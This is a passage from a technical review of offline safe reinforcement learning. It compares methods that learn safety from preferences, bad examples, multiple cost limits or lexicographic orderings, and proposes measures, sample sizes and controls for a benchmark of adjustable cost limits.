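PreSa starts from a policy cloned from all the clips. It then trains the policy to make the actions in better clips more likely than those in worse ones, subject to a safety constraint. The constraint scores each clip by how much more likely the new policy is than the cloned one to take the clip's actions. Safe clips should score above average and unsafe ones below. The setting δ determines how reliably the scores must separate the two groups.

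The table compares PreSa with three other methods that learn from the same kind of feedback, and with BC-Safe, which uses the true costs. Binary Alignment learns from one label per clip, which is positive only if the clip is safe and the better of its pair. BC-Safe-Seg clones the safe clips. Safe-RLHF (CDT) estimates rewards and costs from the feedback, then trains CDT on the estimates.

| Method | Tasks within the limit (of 38) | Reward: Safety-Gymnasium | Reward: BulletSafetyGym | Reward: MetaDrive |
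|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 31 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Binary Alignment | 28 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| BC-Safe-Seg | 21 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Safe-RLHF (CDT) | 12 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| BC-Safe, true costs | 31 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

PreSa matched BC-Safe's count of safe tasks with much less information, although it earned less reward outside MetaDrive. In the main results, its average cost on ten "representative" Safety-Gymnasium tasks was 0.78 times the limit. The average over all 21 tasks was 1.23 times the limit, because the full set includes the hopper and the cheetah, which the main table leaves out and on which PreSa's costs were 5.89 and 4.11 times the limit.

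### What happens when the limit changes

PreSa learns about the cost limit only through the labels, so changing the limit requires relabelling the data and training a new policy. Gong and colleagues report separate results for each limit on four BulletSafetyGym tasks, which most DSRL studies do not do. The table shows their normalised costs converted to approximate raw costs.

| Task | Clips labelled safe at limits of 10 / 20 / 40 | Raw cost at 10 / 20 / 40 | Reward at 10 / 20 / 40 |
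|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Run | 20% / 26% / 40% | 0.4 / 0 / 9 | 0.18 / 0.18 / 0.21 |
| Ball, Circle | 17% / 22% / 40% | 0 / 0.4 / 3 | 0.14 / 0.24 / 0.29 |
| Drone, Run | 58% / 60% / 65% | 4.5 / 5 / 12 | 0.15 / 0.17 / 0.16 |
| Drone, Circle | 23% / 25% / 29% | 13 / 11 / 12 | 0.53 / 0.54 / 0.54 |

On the drone's Circle task, quadrupling the limit had almost no effect on cost or reward because only about 6% of the labels changed. The policy exceeded the limit of 10 by about a third, but its normalized cost averages 0.72 over the three limits, so DSRL's protocol counts it as safe. This is a measured example of the averaging problem, which could only be inferred for BC-All.

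The δ setting had a steadier effect. As it rose from 0.55 to 0.95 in four equal steps, the drone's normalised cost on the same task fell from 2.21 to 1.83, 1.43, 1.13 and 0.72, while its reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54. The ball's cost on the Run task also fell at every step. However, δ is a probability with no fixed relation to cost, and an operator could not adjust it on a finished policy because each value requires another training run.

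### Learning from bad examples

Comparing thousands of clips is laborious, and people may find it easier to point out a few bad drives. In *OSIL*, Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) tested this idea on six DSRL tasks: Velocity for the walker, swimmer and ant, and the harder Circle, easier Goal and easier Button tasks for the Point robot. For each task, they kept only the trajectories with high returns and removed all rewards and costs. From those with the highest 30% of costs, they chose 50 at random and marked them as "non-preferred".

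OSIL trains a network to estimate a cost between 0 and 1 for each step, so that stretches of the bad drives get a higher total cost than stretches of the general collection. A second objective trains the network to represent steps from the same stretch similarly. OSIL then trains a policy to imitate the general collection, while penalising actions predicted to lead to high estimated cost.

Across the six tasks, OSIL's policies were safer than those of four other methods that learned without reward or cost records. Burnwal and colleagues also trained CDT with the true rewards and costs, and OSIL's costs were comparable to CDT's. They normalised costs so that 0 is CDT's cost and 1 is the maximum episodic cost, which means a score of 0 does not show that a policy meets a cost limit. In DSRL's own results, CDT exceeded the average limit on all three navigation tasks used here, so matching CDT's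 cost may not be safe enough.

The estimated costs followed the true totals well for the walker, the ant and Point's Circle task, but only partly for the other three tasks. The walker's bad trajectories had about five times the average cost of the general collection, which made the contrast easy to learn, while the swimmer's had only 1.4 times the average. The size of the contrast doesn't fully explain the results, because it was about twofold in all three navigation tasks, yet the estimates followed the true totals well only in Circle.

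Replacing the estimates with the true costs made little difference on the Velocity tasks and improved the policy on Circle. On Goal and Button, the policies trained on estimates had low costs but earned less reward than those trained on true costs, possibly because the estimates made OSIL avoid some harmless behaviour.

OSIL therefore learns what a person dislikes but gives them no way to adjust how strictly the policy avoids it. A penalty weight fixed before training sets that strictness, at 0.01 for Velocity tasks and 0.005 for navigation tasks.

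### Would people's judgements work as well?

Neither set of DSRL results shows whether current suites can test safety preferences richer than one cost limit, because the same cost function produced the feedback and scored the policy. Computed labels are exact and consistent, but they omit whatever the cost function doesn't measure, such as a near miss at high speed. A person might rate that near miss as worse than rolling slowly over the edge of a hazard. A policy that learned this judgement could be safer in the person's view and still score worse on the benchmark.

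Both studies tested the effect of mistakes in the feedback. When Gong and colleagues flipped 10% of the safety labels at random, PreSa stayed within the limit on all four tasks tested, but when they flipped 30%, it exceeded the limit on two. OSIL still did better than its competitors on Point's Circle task when 20% of the bad examples were ordinary drives, though its results worsened as the share rose to 50%. These errors were random, whereas people tend to make systematic ones. If every judge overlooked moderate speeding, collecting more labels would not correct the mistake.

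The amount of feedback also matters. PreSa's average cost on BulletSafetyGym was about twice the limit with 100 pairs of clips, 1.09 times with 500 and 0.84 times with 2,000. Using all 10,000 pairs reduced it only to 0.81 times. Providing 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 safety labels per task is still a lot of work for people.

Gong and colleagues ran one test with people, using two tasks from a separate driving simulator: crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. People compared clips by how well the car did the task and separately labelled each clip safe or unsafe. For comparison, they also gave an overall preference that combined performance and safety. Later, people judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each drive.

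They judged 85% of PreSa's drives safe, against 77% for a policy trained on the overall preferences and 63% for Safe-RLHF. If each method made 30 drives per task, which fits PreSa's percentages, they judged 51 of PreSa's 60 drives safe and 46 of 60 for the policy trained on overall preferences, a gap that could easily be chance. The test shows that PreSa can learn from human feedback, but it gives only weak evidence that asking about task quality and safety separately is better.

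### Three ways to state what matters

For preferences as settings, an operator needs some way to express the relative importance of several harms. Consider three hypothetical driving policies:

| Policy | Collisions per trip | Speeding steps per trip | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 30 | 36 |
| B | 0 | 20 | 34 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 40 |

Three operators can all consider a collision worse than a step of speeding and still choose different policies. The first allows no collisions and at most 30 speeding steps. Two policies qualify, and the operator chooses A because it has the higher return. The second ranks collisions first, speeding second and return last, and chooses B. The third subtracts 10 points from the return for a collision and 1 for each speeding step, and chooses C, which scores 30 against 6 for A and 14 for B.

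A benchmark that adds collisions and speeding into one cost would give these policies totals of 30, 20 and 1, and so would rank the policy that crashes as the safest.

### Several limits at once

*CORMA* (Ni, You and colleagues, 2026) gives a policy a separate limit for each kind of cost. Its tasks use robots from BulletSafetyGym and Safety-Gymnasium. The two-constraint versions limit driving too fast and either boundary violations or collisions. The three-constraint versions add a limit on driving too slowly, so a policy can't meet the other two by standing still.

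CORMA extends CDT by counting down several remaining budgets instead of one. It also chooses the target return, which an operator has to set by hand for CDT. At each step, a separate network for each constraint predicts the return that is feasible with what remains of that constraint's budget. Another network, the router, weights these predictions. CORMA combines them, draws a target return from the result, and passes it to a sequence model that chooses the action.

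Each prediction is a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ². With router weights α that add up to 1, the combined mean is:

μ = (Σ αᵢμᵢ / σᵢ²) / (Σ αᵢ / σᵢ²)

Suppose the collision network predicts a return of 40 with a variance of 4, the speeding network predicts 30 with a variance of 1, and the router weights them equally. The combined mean is 32, close to the more confident prediction. If the variances were swapped, it would be 38, well above the return that the speeding budget seems to allow. The formula gives more influence to the more confident prediction even when the other budget is stricter, so the router has to learn to give a tight budget more weight.

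Ni and colleagues divide each cost by its own limit and use the largest ratio as the safety score. A policy at half its collision limit and 1.3 times its speeding limit scores 1.3 and fails. This prevents a low cost of one kind from offsetting a high cost of another, which can happen when a benchmark adds costs together.

In the main comparison, CORMA met every limit on all ten tasks. CAPS did so on seven, as did CCAC, an earlier method whose policy also takes the limit as an input. An adapted version of CDT did so on one.

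A more detailed test used five combinations of limits from the training data for each version of the Circle tasks for the ball, car and drone. CORMA met every limit in 26 of 30 cases. The table shows how many combinations each method met in part of this test.

| Method | Two constraints, all robots (of 15) | Three constraints, ball (of 5) | Three constraints, car (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORMA | 15 | 4 | 3 |
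| CAPS, adapted | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| CCAC, adapted | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| CDT, adapted | 4 | 0 | 1 |

With two constraints, CORMA was no safer by this count than CAPS or CCAC. It was safer with three, except that it only matched CAPS on the car task. The remaining violations exceeded a limit by at most 9%.

These scores are not comparable with scores on the ordinary DSRL tasks. On the Point robot's three-constraint Button task, CORMA earned a reward of 0.90 on DSRL's scale and BC-Safe earned 0.70. BC-Safe earned only 0.06 and 0.16 on DSRL's two Button tasks for the same robot. Extra constraints cannot make a task easier, so the recordings, limits or scoring must differ greatly from DSRL's.

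### How far the limits moved

Ni and colleagues also tested combinations of limits that were absent from training. They measured how far each new combination was from the nearest training combination, using the root mean square of the relative changes in the limits. A "slight" shift is up to 5%, a "moderate" one 5 to 10% and a "severe" one 10 to 15%.

If all limits move together, a severe shift can change a limit of 20 only as far as 17 or 23. If only one of three limits moves, it can change by about 26% for the same distance. Some tests tighten one limit while loosening another, which a policy with a single setting could not follow.

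These steps are much finer than DSRL's doublings. The main zero-shot test used the drone's three-constraint Circle task. CORMA kept all three costs within their limits at every distance, while the other methods' violations grew.

As with CAPS, staying within a moved limit does not prove that the policy responded to it. A policy whose costs were at 95% of their limits still just passes when all limits fall by 5%. CORMA's largest cost on this task was 0.95 of its limit in the main results, so if the limits tightened by 10% or more, it would have had to lower that cost to pass. That is encouraging, provided the results are not averages over tightened and loosened limits. Stronger evidence would be each cost changing with its own limit while the other costs stayed the same.

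### Safety first, reward second

With a strict ranking of goals, a designer doesn't have to decide how many speeding steps are as bad as a collision. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. *LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to offline safe RL, using the example of a car that must avoid collisions, then obey traffic rules, and only then save fuel or make passengers comfortable.

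A strict order can be extreme when applied literally. If one policy averages 0.10 collisions with a return of 40 and another averages 0.11 with a return of 80, the first ranks higher, and it would even if the difference were a thousandth of a collision. Measured averages are almost never exactly equal, so the reward would hardly ever affect the ranking.

LexiSafe's single-cost version avoids this by bringing back a cost limit. It first looks for the policy with the lowest cost, then for the one with the highest reward among policies whose average cost is at most κ. Both searches stay close to the recorded behaviour. In the second search, any policy within the limit counts as safe enough, so that search is the same problem that DSRL already poses.

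LexiSafe differs mainly in training. Each update first adjusts the policy to reduce cost, then adjusts it to raise reward. The second step includes a variable cost penalty like BCQ-Lag's. The first step may give a safer starting point, but the result still depends on the cost limit and on good cost estimates.

A second version of LexiSafe handles several costs in order of importance. Yang and colleagues report that both versions outperformed the comparison methods on DSRL tasks. Testing the order itself requires tasks in which reducing the less important harm would increase the more important one. An order also limits the operator, who can swap two harms but cannot make speeding, for example, 10% more important.

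### Weights and the frontier

Multi-objective RL usually gives the policy a list of weights that add up to 1, one for each objective. *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (Zhu, Dang and Grover, 2023) introduced D4MORL, a suite of offline datasets for training such policies. Its simulated robot tasks have two or three objectives, such as running fast and using little energy. A single trained policy should produce a different trade-off for each set of weights.

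The suite judges the whole collection of trade-offs. Suppose that three settings produce the following scores, where higher is better and both scales start at 0:

| Setting | Speed | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Economical | 1 | 5 |
| Balanced | 3 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 1 |

Hypervolume is the total area of the rectangles that these points form with the origin, counting overlaps once. The best energy score is 5 for speeds from 0 to 1, 4 for speeds from 1 to 3, and 1 for speeds from 3 to 5, so the area is 1 × 5 + 2 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 15. A larger area means better trade-offs overall.

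Sparsity is the sum of the squared gaps between neighbouring points on both scales, divided by the number of neighbouring pairs. Lower sparsity is better. The speed gaps are 2 and 2, and the energy gaps are 1 and 3, so the sparsity is (4 + 4 + 1 + 9) / 2 = 9. If a fourth setting produced a speed of 4 and an energy score of 3, hypervolume would rise to 17 and sparsity would fall to 4.

Low sparsity means that many intermediate behaviours are available, which is close to what an operator wants for fine adjustment. But neither sparsity nor hypervolume depends on which weights produced which point. Both scores would stay the same if the policy ran fastest when told to save energy and slowest when told to hurry. Neither measure sets a minimum score for any objective, so if one objective were safety, a reckless policy could increase the hypervolume by being very fast.

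A weight also works differently from a limit. Like a fixed fine for each collision, it sets how much reward one unit of cost is worth, and the resulting cost depends on the trade-offs available in the task.

In the Goal task, the careful driver has a return of 39.6 and no cost, and the direct driver has a return of 44 and a cost of 80. Suppose a third driver has a return of 40 and a cost of 20. With a cost limit of 20, an operator choosing one driver would pick the third. If the operator instead scores drivers by return minus w times cost, the careful driver wins when w is above 0.055 and the direct driver wins when w is below it. The third driver never wins, and a tiny change in w around 0.055 can move the chosen driver's cost from 0 to 80.

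The operator could use the direct driver in a quarter of episodes and the careful one in the rest. The average cost would be 20 and the average return 40.7, which beats the third driver and satisfies a limit on average cost. But each episode would be either spotless or reckless, which is not what most people mean by moderate caution.

### Adjusting a trained network from inside

Another approach is to alter the trained network directly instead of giving it an input to follow. Two networks with the same structure can be blended by averaging their parameters:

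θ = (1 − a) × θ_fast + a × θ_careful

θ stands for all of a network's parameters, and a ranges from 0 to 1. The formula produces a single intermediate policy, whereas CAPS switches between two policies from step to step. It works best when both networks started from the same trained network, because unrelated networks may store similar skills in incompatible ways.

*Rewarded soups* (Ramé et al., 2023) mostly studies language and image models, but one experiment used a simulated humanoid. Ramé and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of its control policy to run fast and another to run fast without large, forceful movements. Blends of the two gave intermediate trade-offs. The experiment had rewards and penalties but no cost limit.

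In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. They edited its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes from each observation. By changing those that tracked the cheese's position, they could partly control where the network went. The edits changed the policy's destination rather than its caution, and the task had no safety cost.

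Both methods give an operator a number that can be adjusted continuously. That number has no built-in relation to hazards or collisions, so halving it may not halve the cost. Researchers would have to measure the relation on tasks with separately recorded costs and check that reducing one harm does not increase another.

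## What would a benchmark need to test fine-grained modulation?

A benchmark for fine-grained modulation would need to test whether small changes in a policy's setting produce small, useful and repeatable changes in its cost. Liu and colleagues list adapting to new cost limits without retraining among the open problems of offline safe RL. Published studies already include parts of such a test, for example sweeps over many limits. The mid-episode changes, the full set of controls and most of the measures below are proposals that nobody has yet validated as a benchmark.

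### The desired response curve

A policy should stay under its limit, and its cost should rise with the limit only while the extra cost buys more return. Suppose that a task has this reward-cost frontier:

| Cost limit | Highest expected return | Lowest cost that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | 36 | 20 |
| 30 | 39 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 |

For cost limits up to 40, the best policy uses the full limit, although each additional 10 units of cost adds less reward than the previous 10. Above 40, additional cost adds no reward, so the desired response curve is flat.

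The simplest target for a response curve is a straight line where cost equals the limit, but that line ignores this flat part. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than DSRL, draws such a line and labels it "Ideal". Its method uses the recordings to estimate the best return achievable within a limit, then uses that estimate to guide the policy. The paper tests one trained policy at nine limits, from 10% to 90% of each task's maximum cost. Violations are easy to spot because they lie above the line, but the line would be a poor basis for a score.

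In the example, a policy that follows the frontier has a cost of 40 at limits of 50 and 60. Its average distance from the line over the six limits is (10 + 20) / 6 = 5. A second policy has the same returns but incurs costs of 50 and 60 at those limits. Its average distance is zero, so it scores better even though it causes more harm.

GAS's results on the car version of BulletSafetyGym's Run task may be a real case. Its normalised reward was 0.99 at both tight limits (10 to 30% of the maximum cost) and loose ones (70 to 90%), while its normalised cost rose from 0.19 to 0.69. With a maximum cost of about 40, the raw cost would have risen from roughly 1.5 to 22 with almost no gain in reward. A policy that stayed at 1.5 would be safer but would lie much further from the line at loose limits.

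*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) tests a similar problem more carefully. Its experiment in a small grid world measured the error between requested and obtained returns, with a match expected only where the requested return was achievable. As a check, the study then requested the returns that the agent had just produced. Researchers could do the same with costs by asking a policy for a cost it has already reached.

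### Scoring one policy

Any score for lost return needs a reference to compare the policy with, and we propose two. The first is the same offline method trained separately for each limit, which shows how much return a policy loses by being adjustable. The second is an expert trained by trial and error in the simulator, which gives a better estimate of the frontier. A score based only on the second would mix the return lost to adjustability with the return lost to learning offline.

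Consider an invented policy on the task above, with references that happen to reach the frontier:

| Limit κ | Policy's cost C(κ) | Policy's return R(κ) | Reference cost | Reference return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 18 | 34 | 20 | 36 |
| 30 | 17 | 34 | 30 | 39 |
| 40 | 34 | 39 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 38 | 39 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 36 | 39 | 40 | 40 |

The violation is the same relative excess as in the earlier calculation for BC-All, but reported for each limit instead of averaged:

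V(κ) = max(0, C(κ)/κ − 1)

It is 0.2 at a limit of 10 and zero elsewhere.

The return lost is the difference from the reference:

L(κ) = R_ref(κ) − R(κ)

The loss is 2 at a cost limit of 20, 5 at 30, and 1 at each of the looser limits. It isn't meaningful at 10, where the policy got its return by exceeding the limit. At 30, where the loss is largest, the policy's cost stays flat although a higher cost would allow more return.

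A third measure, wasted cost, captures spending that buys nothing:

W(κ) = max(0, C(κ) − lowest reference cost that earns at least R(κ))

The policy earns 39 at limits of 40, 50 and 60. The reference for a limit of 30 earns the same at a cost of 30, so the policy's wasted costs are 4, 8 and 6. Unlike distance from the line, this measure doesn't penalise a flat curve where extra cost no longer raises reward.

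Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, aim for a policy whose expected return consistently rises with the return requested. A corresponding measure of monotonicity for cost, applied only over the range where extra cost is useful, could be:

M = 1 − (sum of falls in cost) / (sum of all changes in cost, ignoring sign)

As the limit rises from 10 to 40, the policy's cost changes by +6, −1 and +17, so M = 1 − 1/24 = 0.96. The score is high even though most of the change comes from a single jump. A policy that ignored the limit would score about 0.5 on average from noise, so 0.5 represents no control. A policy whose cost doesn't change at all needs to be marked separately as unresponsive.

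The smallest reliable step accounts for jumps in cost as the limit changes. It is the smallest change h for which every pair of tested limits h apart in the useful range meets two conditions. Cost must rise by between 0.5h and 1.5h from the lower limit to the higher one, and the 95% confidence interval for that rise must exclude zero. The factors 0.5 and 1.5 are a judgement about what counts as predictable, so a benchmark should fix them in advance.

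The invented policy fails at h = 10 because its cost drops when the limit goes from 20 to 30, then rises by 17 when the limit goes from 30 to 40. It fails at h = 20 because its cost rises by only 5 between limits of 10 and 30. At h = 30, the only pair of limits is 10 and 40, and the cost rises by 22, which is within the accepted range. The smallest reliable step is therefore 30, if enough episodes confirm the rise. An operator could use this policy at two levels of caution, although its dial appears to offer six.

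Some errors are regular enough to correct. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the returns CDT achieved differed from those requested, but that the relationship between the two could be learned from data. Its theorem splits the error into a random part that shrinks with more data, a small bias and a negligible remainder. The theorem assumes that transitions are nearly deterministic and that the recorded data adequately cover the requested returns, so it may not apply to highly random tasks. A benchmark could score each policy before and after a fixed number of calibration episodes. The second score would show whether a simple conversion table makes the target return setting usable, although someone with only recorded data could not collect those episodes safely.

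The last measure covers side effects. For another cost j with its own limit κⱼ, the unwanted change is:

Uⱼ = largest change in Cⱼ from its value at the default setting, divided by κⱼ

Suppose hazards and vases have separate costs, and the limit on vase contacts is 5. Tightening the hazard limit from 40 to 10 raises vase contacts from 2 to 4 per episode, so U = 2/5 = 0.4. The policy still meets the vase limit, but part of the reduction in hazard cost came from touching vases more often.

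A benchmark should also test whether changing the hazard limit affects the car's general driving skill. On a layout without hazards, the car should drive the same way at every limit. If it reaches 20 goals at a limit of 40 and only 15 at a limit of 10, it has become slower everywhere instead of more careful near hazards. Researchers should also report CVaR at each limit, because a policy's average cost could rise smoothly with the limit if it simply drove recklessly in more episodes.

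### How many test episodes?

The number of episodes needed depends on how much the cost varies between episodes and how small a change the benchmark should detect. For two settings tested on independent episodes, the usual approximation is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Here n is the number of episodes per setting, σ is the standard deviation of episodic cost and Δ is the difference between the two average costs. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

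Suppose σ is 20 and the average costs are 20 and 25. The formula gives about 251 episodes per setting. With DSRL's usual 60 episodes per limit, the smallest difference researchers could detect with the same reliability is about 10. The table gives approximate episode counts per setting for other cases.

| Standard deviation | To detect a difference of 10 | To detect a difference of 5 | To detect a difference of 2 |
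|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63 | 251 | 1,570 |
| 40 | 251 | 1,000 | 6,300 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 |

A standard deviation of 20 is only an assumption, and it is probably too low for many navigation tasks. The results of Tetteh and Fleming make it possible to calculate a minimum. If the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost well above the overall mean, the costs must be spread out by at least:

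σ ≥ (CVaR − mean cost) / 3

σ equals its lower bound when every episode in the worst tenth has the same cost and all other episodes share a lower cost. Any variation within either group makes σ larger. For the nine results in their first comparison, the lower bound ranges from 21 to 135.

Two of their policies have average costs close to the 20 in the example. CPO on Point's easier Goal task has a mean of 19 and a CVaR of 139, so its standard deviation is at least 40. With that much variation, distinguishing an average cost of 20 from one of 25 would take about 1,000 episodes per setting. OQ-SAC on Point's easier Push task has a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204, so its standard deviation is at least 61 and the same comparison would take about 2,400 episodes. Both policies learned online and earned little return, so the numbers for a useful offline policy could be quite different.

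A pilot study could replace these estimates with measurements. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026), which tests AI models that control robots, ran 50 episodes of each of 54 task variants, then drew smaller samples from this pool 10,000 times to see how much the overall score varied at each sample size. For a safety benchmark, the same procedure would show how often a small sample ranks two settings in the wrong order. The pool must be much larger than the samples, because the apparent variation falls to zero once a sample includes the whole pool.

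### Why more episodes are not enough

Extra test episodes cannot remove the differences between training runs. With S training runs and n episodes per run, the variance of the average cost is:

σ_b² / S + σ² / (S × n)

σ_b is the standard deviation between the true average costs of the trained policies. Suppose that it is 5 and that σ is 20. Three policies tested for 251 episodes each give a standard error of 3.0, and unlimited episodes would reduce it only to 2.9. Ten policies tested for 75 episodes each need about the same total number of episodes and give a standard error of 1.7.

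Results can vary widely between training runs of the same configuration. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) repeated one configuration in MetaDrive and tested each trained policy for 50 episodes. On the easy roads, the share of episodes that the study classed as catastrophes ranged from 8% to 50% between runs. The standard deviation between runs was about 12 to 13 percentage points at all three levels of difficulty. If the 50 episodes are independent, chance in testing can produce a standard deviation of at most 7 points. Because the variances add, differences between the trained policies must contribute a standard deviation of at least 9 points.

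*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) reports standard deviations over three training seeds for offline learners. On five of the Point robot's tasks, the standard deviations for six existing methods range from 0.13 to 4.01, with a median of about 1.0. If these are normalised costs, as the scale of the accompanying rewards suggests, the typical standard deviation is about as large as the cost limit. Standard deviations from only three runs are imprecise, but variation on this scale would obscure a difference of 5 between two methods.

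A modulation test can avoid part of this problem by comparing each trained policy's cost at different limits. If a policy's cost exceeds the limit by 8 at limits of both 20 and 25, its cost still rises by the correct amount, 5. The rise may differ between training runs, so researchers should calculate it for each run and report the spread.

Shared starting states reduce the variation between episodes in a similar way. Tetteh and Fleming give every policy the same numbered sequence of starting seeds, so a policy doesn't look safer because it faced easier layouts. If researchers also use the same layouts for both settings, the required number of layouts is the earlier n multiplied by (1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two costs on the same layout. The 251 episodes per setting fall to about 126 with ρ = 0.5 and about 50 with ρ = 0.8. Researchers need to measure the correlation,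 because two cars that start in the same place may soon take different routes and meet different hazards.

Testing could also proceed in two stages. In the first, researchers might run 30 episodes at each of nine limits from 10 to 50, in steps of 5. If σ is 20, this measures the average slope of the response curve to within about 0.2, where the desired slope in the useful range is 1. In the second, they would run 251 new episodes at each limit in two pairs chosen in advance, such as 20 with 25 and 40 with 45. The two stages need 1,274 episodes per trained policy, compared with 2,259 for running 251 at every limit, but they would confirm the smallest step at only two places on the curve.

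Extra episodes are most useful on tasks with highly variable scores. *JustRUA* (2026), another study of AI agents that control robots, ran 23 high-variance tasks repeatedly and 19 others once. Its 111 episodes gave a more stable overall score than running all 42 tasks three times, which takes 126 episodes. It also used the same layouts, fixed in advance, for every configuration.

### Data and controls

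A dense grid of cost limits is the easiest part to adopt. GAS was tested on a sweep of limits, Hu and colleagues varied the target cost for trained QPT and CDT policies, and Bai and colleagues tested one policy at several limits. The GAS sweep uses steps of 10% of the maximum cost, which could be 4 units on one task and 40 on another. Its 12 tasks are all Run or Circle, so it doesn't cover the random layouts of Goal, Button and Push. A modulation benchmark should choose each task's grid based on where allowing more cost still increases return.

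The benchmark also needs a rule for setting any input other than the cost limit. If an operator changes CDT's return target and cost limit together, for example, they cannot tell which one altered the policy's behaviour. The GAS study held the cost limit at 20% of the maximum cost and varied the return target. GAS stayed safe as the target rose, but a version trained without relabelled targets was safe only over a narrow range of targets. For policies that take both inputs, the benchmark should include this test with every sweep of the cost limit.

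To test whether a policy can fill a gap in the range of costs, researchers could use DSRL's discarding filter to delete every run with a cost between 25 and 35, for example, and then test a policy trained on the rest at limits of 20, 30 and 40. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) did something similar for returns, removing the highest-return runs from two datasets and comparing requested with achieved returns. The decision transformer often missed targets in thinly covered regions. Because the removed runs were at the top of the range, the experiment mainly tested extrapolation.

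Deleting whole runs still leaves some information about the withheld costs in the data. A run with a total cost of 60 will usually have a remaining cost of about 30 at some point, and CDT trains on the remaining cost at every step, so it would still train on values near 30 if runs with that total were deleted. GAS also trains on shorter segments of runs. The test would therefore show whether a policy can start an episode with an unfamiliar allowance, but not whether it can handle a value absent from its training data. Comparing it with a policy trained after deleting the same number of runs at random would separate the effect of the gap from the effect of having less data.

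Policies that accept limits during training also need to be tested on limits withheld from training. Ni and colleagues tested CORMA on nine tasks with combinations of limits absent from training, and it met every limit. Each combination was within about 5% of one used in training, and the score measured compliance. A modulation test would add combinations further from those used in training and measure how each cost changed as the limits changed.

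A benchmark could also change the limit during an episode. Halfway through, researchers would save the simulator's state and continue from it twice, once with the remaining allowance kept at 20 and once with it cut to 10. Both runs share the same starting state and history, so earlier driving can't explain a difference in their later costs. Researchers could test CDT and CAPS this way without modifying them, because both methods use the remaining allowance at every step. If a car's accumulated cost already exceeds a new total limit, the benchmark should count only the cost added after the change.

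A benchmark should log each type of cost separately. Tetteh and Fleming describe the cost in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks as a sum of separate yes-or-no signals, so researchers can log hazards and vases separately during tests, even where DSRL's recordings contain only the total. To train a policy with a separate limit for each cost, they would need new recordings or a reliable way to reconstruct the individual costs from the old ones.

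As another control, researchers could train the same network with the limits randomly shuffled between examples, so that the limit input carries no information. Any apparent response to the limit from this policy is noise, and the limits it still meets show how much of the compliance score a policy can achieve without responding to the limit.

Existing results show why a fixed policy is a useful check. FISOR doesn't use a cost limit, so its normalised cost in the GAS comparison should be almost five times higher at the tight limits than at the loose ones. On Point's easier Circle task, the reported values are 1.23 and 0.92, a ratio of only 1.3, although the reward is the same. Either the costs were normalised differently or some entries are wrong. The raw costs calculated above for GAS on the car's Run task are therefore less certain too.

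Finally, researchers should select training settings and checkpoints without running policies in the test environment. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) found that scores in ordinary offline learning varied more between training settings than between random seeds for 92% of their combinations of algorithm and dataset. Among the best quarter of settings, the two sources of variation were about equal.

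One option is fitted Q evaluation, which estimates a finished policy's return from recorded data. Omi and colleagues cite earlier work in which this method could often rank policies without further use of the environment. A correct ranking is enough to choose the policy with the highest return, but checking a policy against a safety limit requires an accurate estimate of its cost. For a first benchmark, it would be safer to choose one configuration on separate development tasks and keep it fixed for the test tasks.

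### Cost, gaming and realism

Training the fixed-limit reference policies takes a lot of computation. With six tasks, nine limits and five training seeds, one offline method needs 6 × 9 × 5 = 270 of them. That is about a sixth of the 1,710 policies that DSRL's main comparison needed for the five algorithms that require retraining. Testing the 30 adjustable policies under the two-stage plan would take about 38,000 episodes, or up to 38 million simulator steps, equivalent to 38 of the million-step training runs that Tetteh and Fleming used. High-variance tasks would need more episodes.

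This is a manageable amount of work for a shared benchmark but a lot for a single method paper. Omi and colleagues released every policy they trained, along with its settings and scores. If the benchmark's maintainers did the same with the references, later researchers would only have to train and test their own adjustable policy.

Researchers may also optimise for detailed measures once they are published. A policy could follow any limit almost perfectly by driving carefully and then parking in a hazard until it had used up its allowance. Its cost would rise smoothly with the limit, its smallest reliable step could be tiny, and it would never violate the limit. Measures of lost return and wasted cost would reveal this behaviour, so the benchmark should not merge its measures into one score.

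Choosing favourable tasks is harder to detect. Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 to 15 from their 57 continuous-control datasets. In roughly 20 to 25% of the subsets, the best algorithm was not the one that won on the full set. With subsets of 25 datasets, the share fell to about 10%. A modulation benchmark with six tasks could therefore describe how each policy responds on those tasks, but it would be weak evidence for a general ranking of methods. Maintainers could reduce deliberate tuning by fixing the task list and drawing the test limits and layouts only after researchers submit their policies.

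The most serious doubt is whether simulated costs represent real safety preferences. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) used ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks and reports that each step's cost was either zero or one. Success on the benchmark would therefore show that a method can control the number of violations, but not that it can control the harm people care about.

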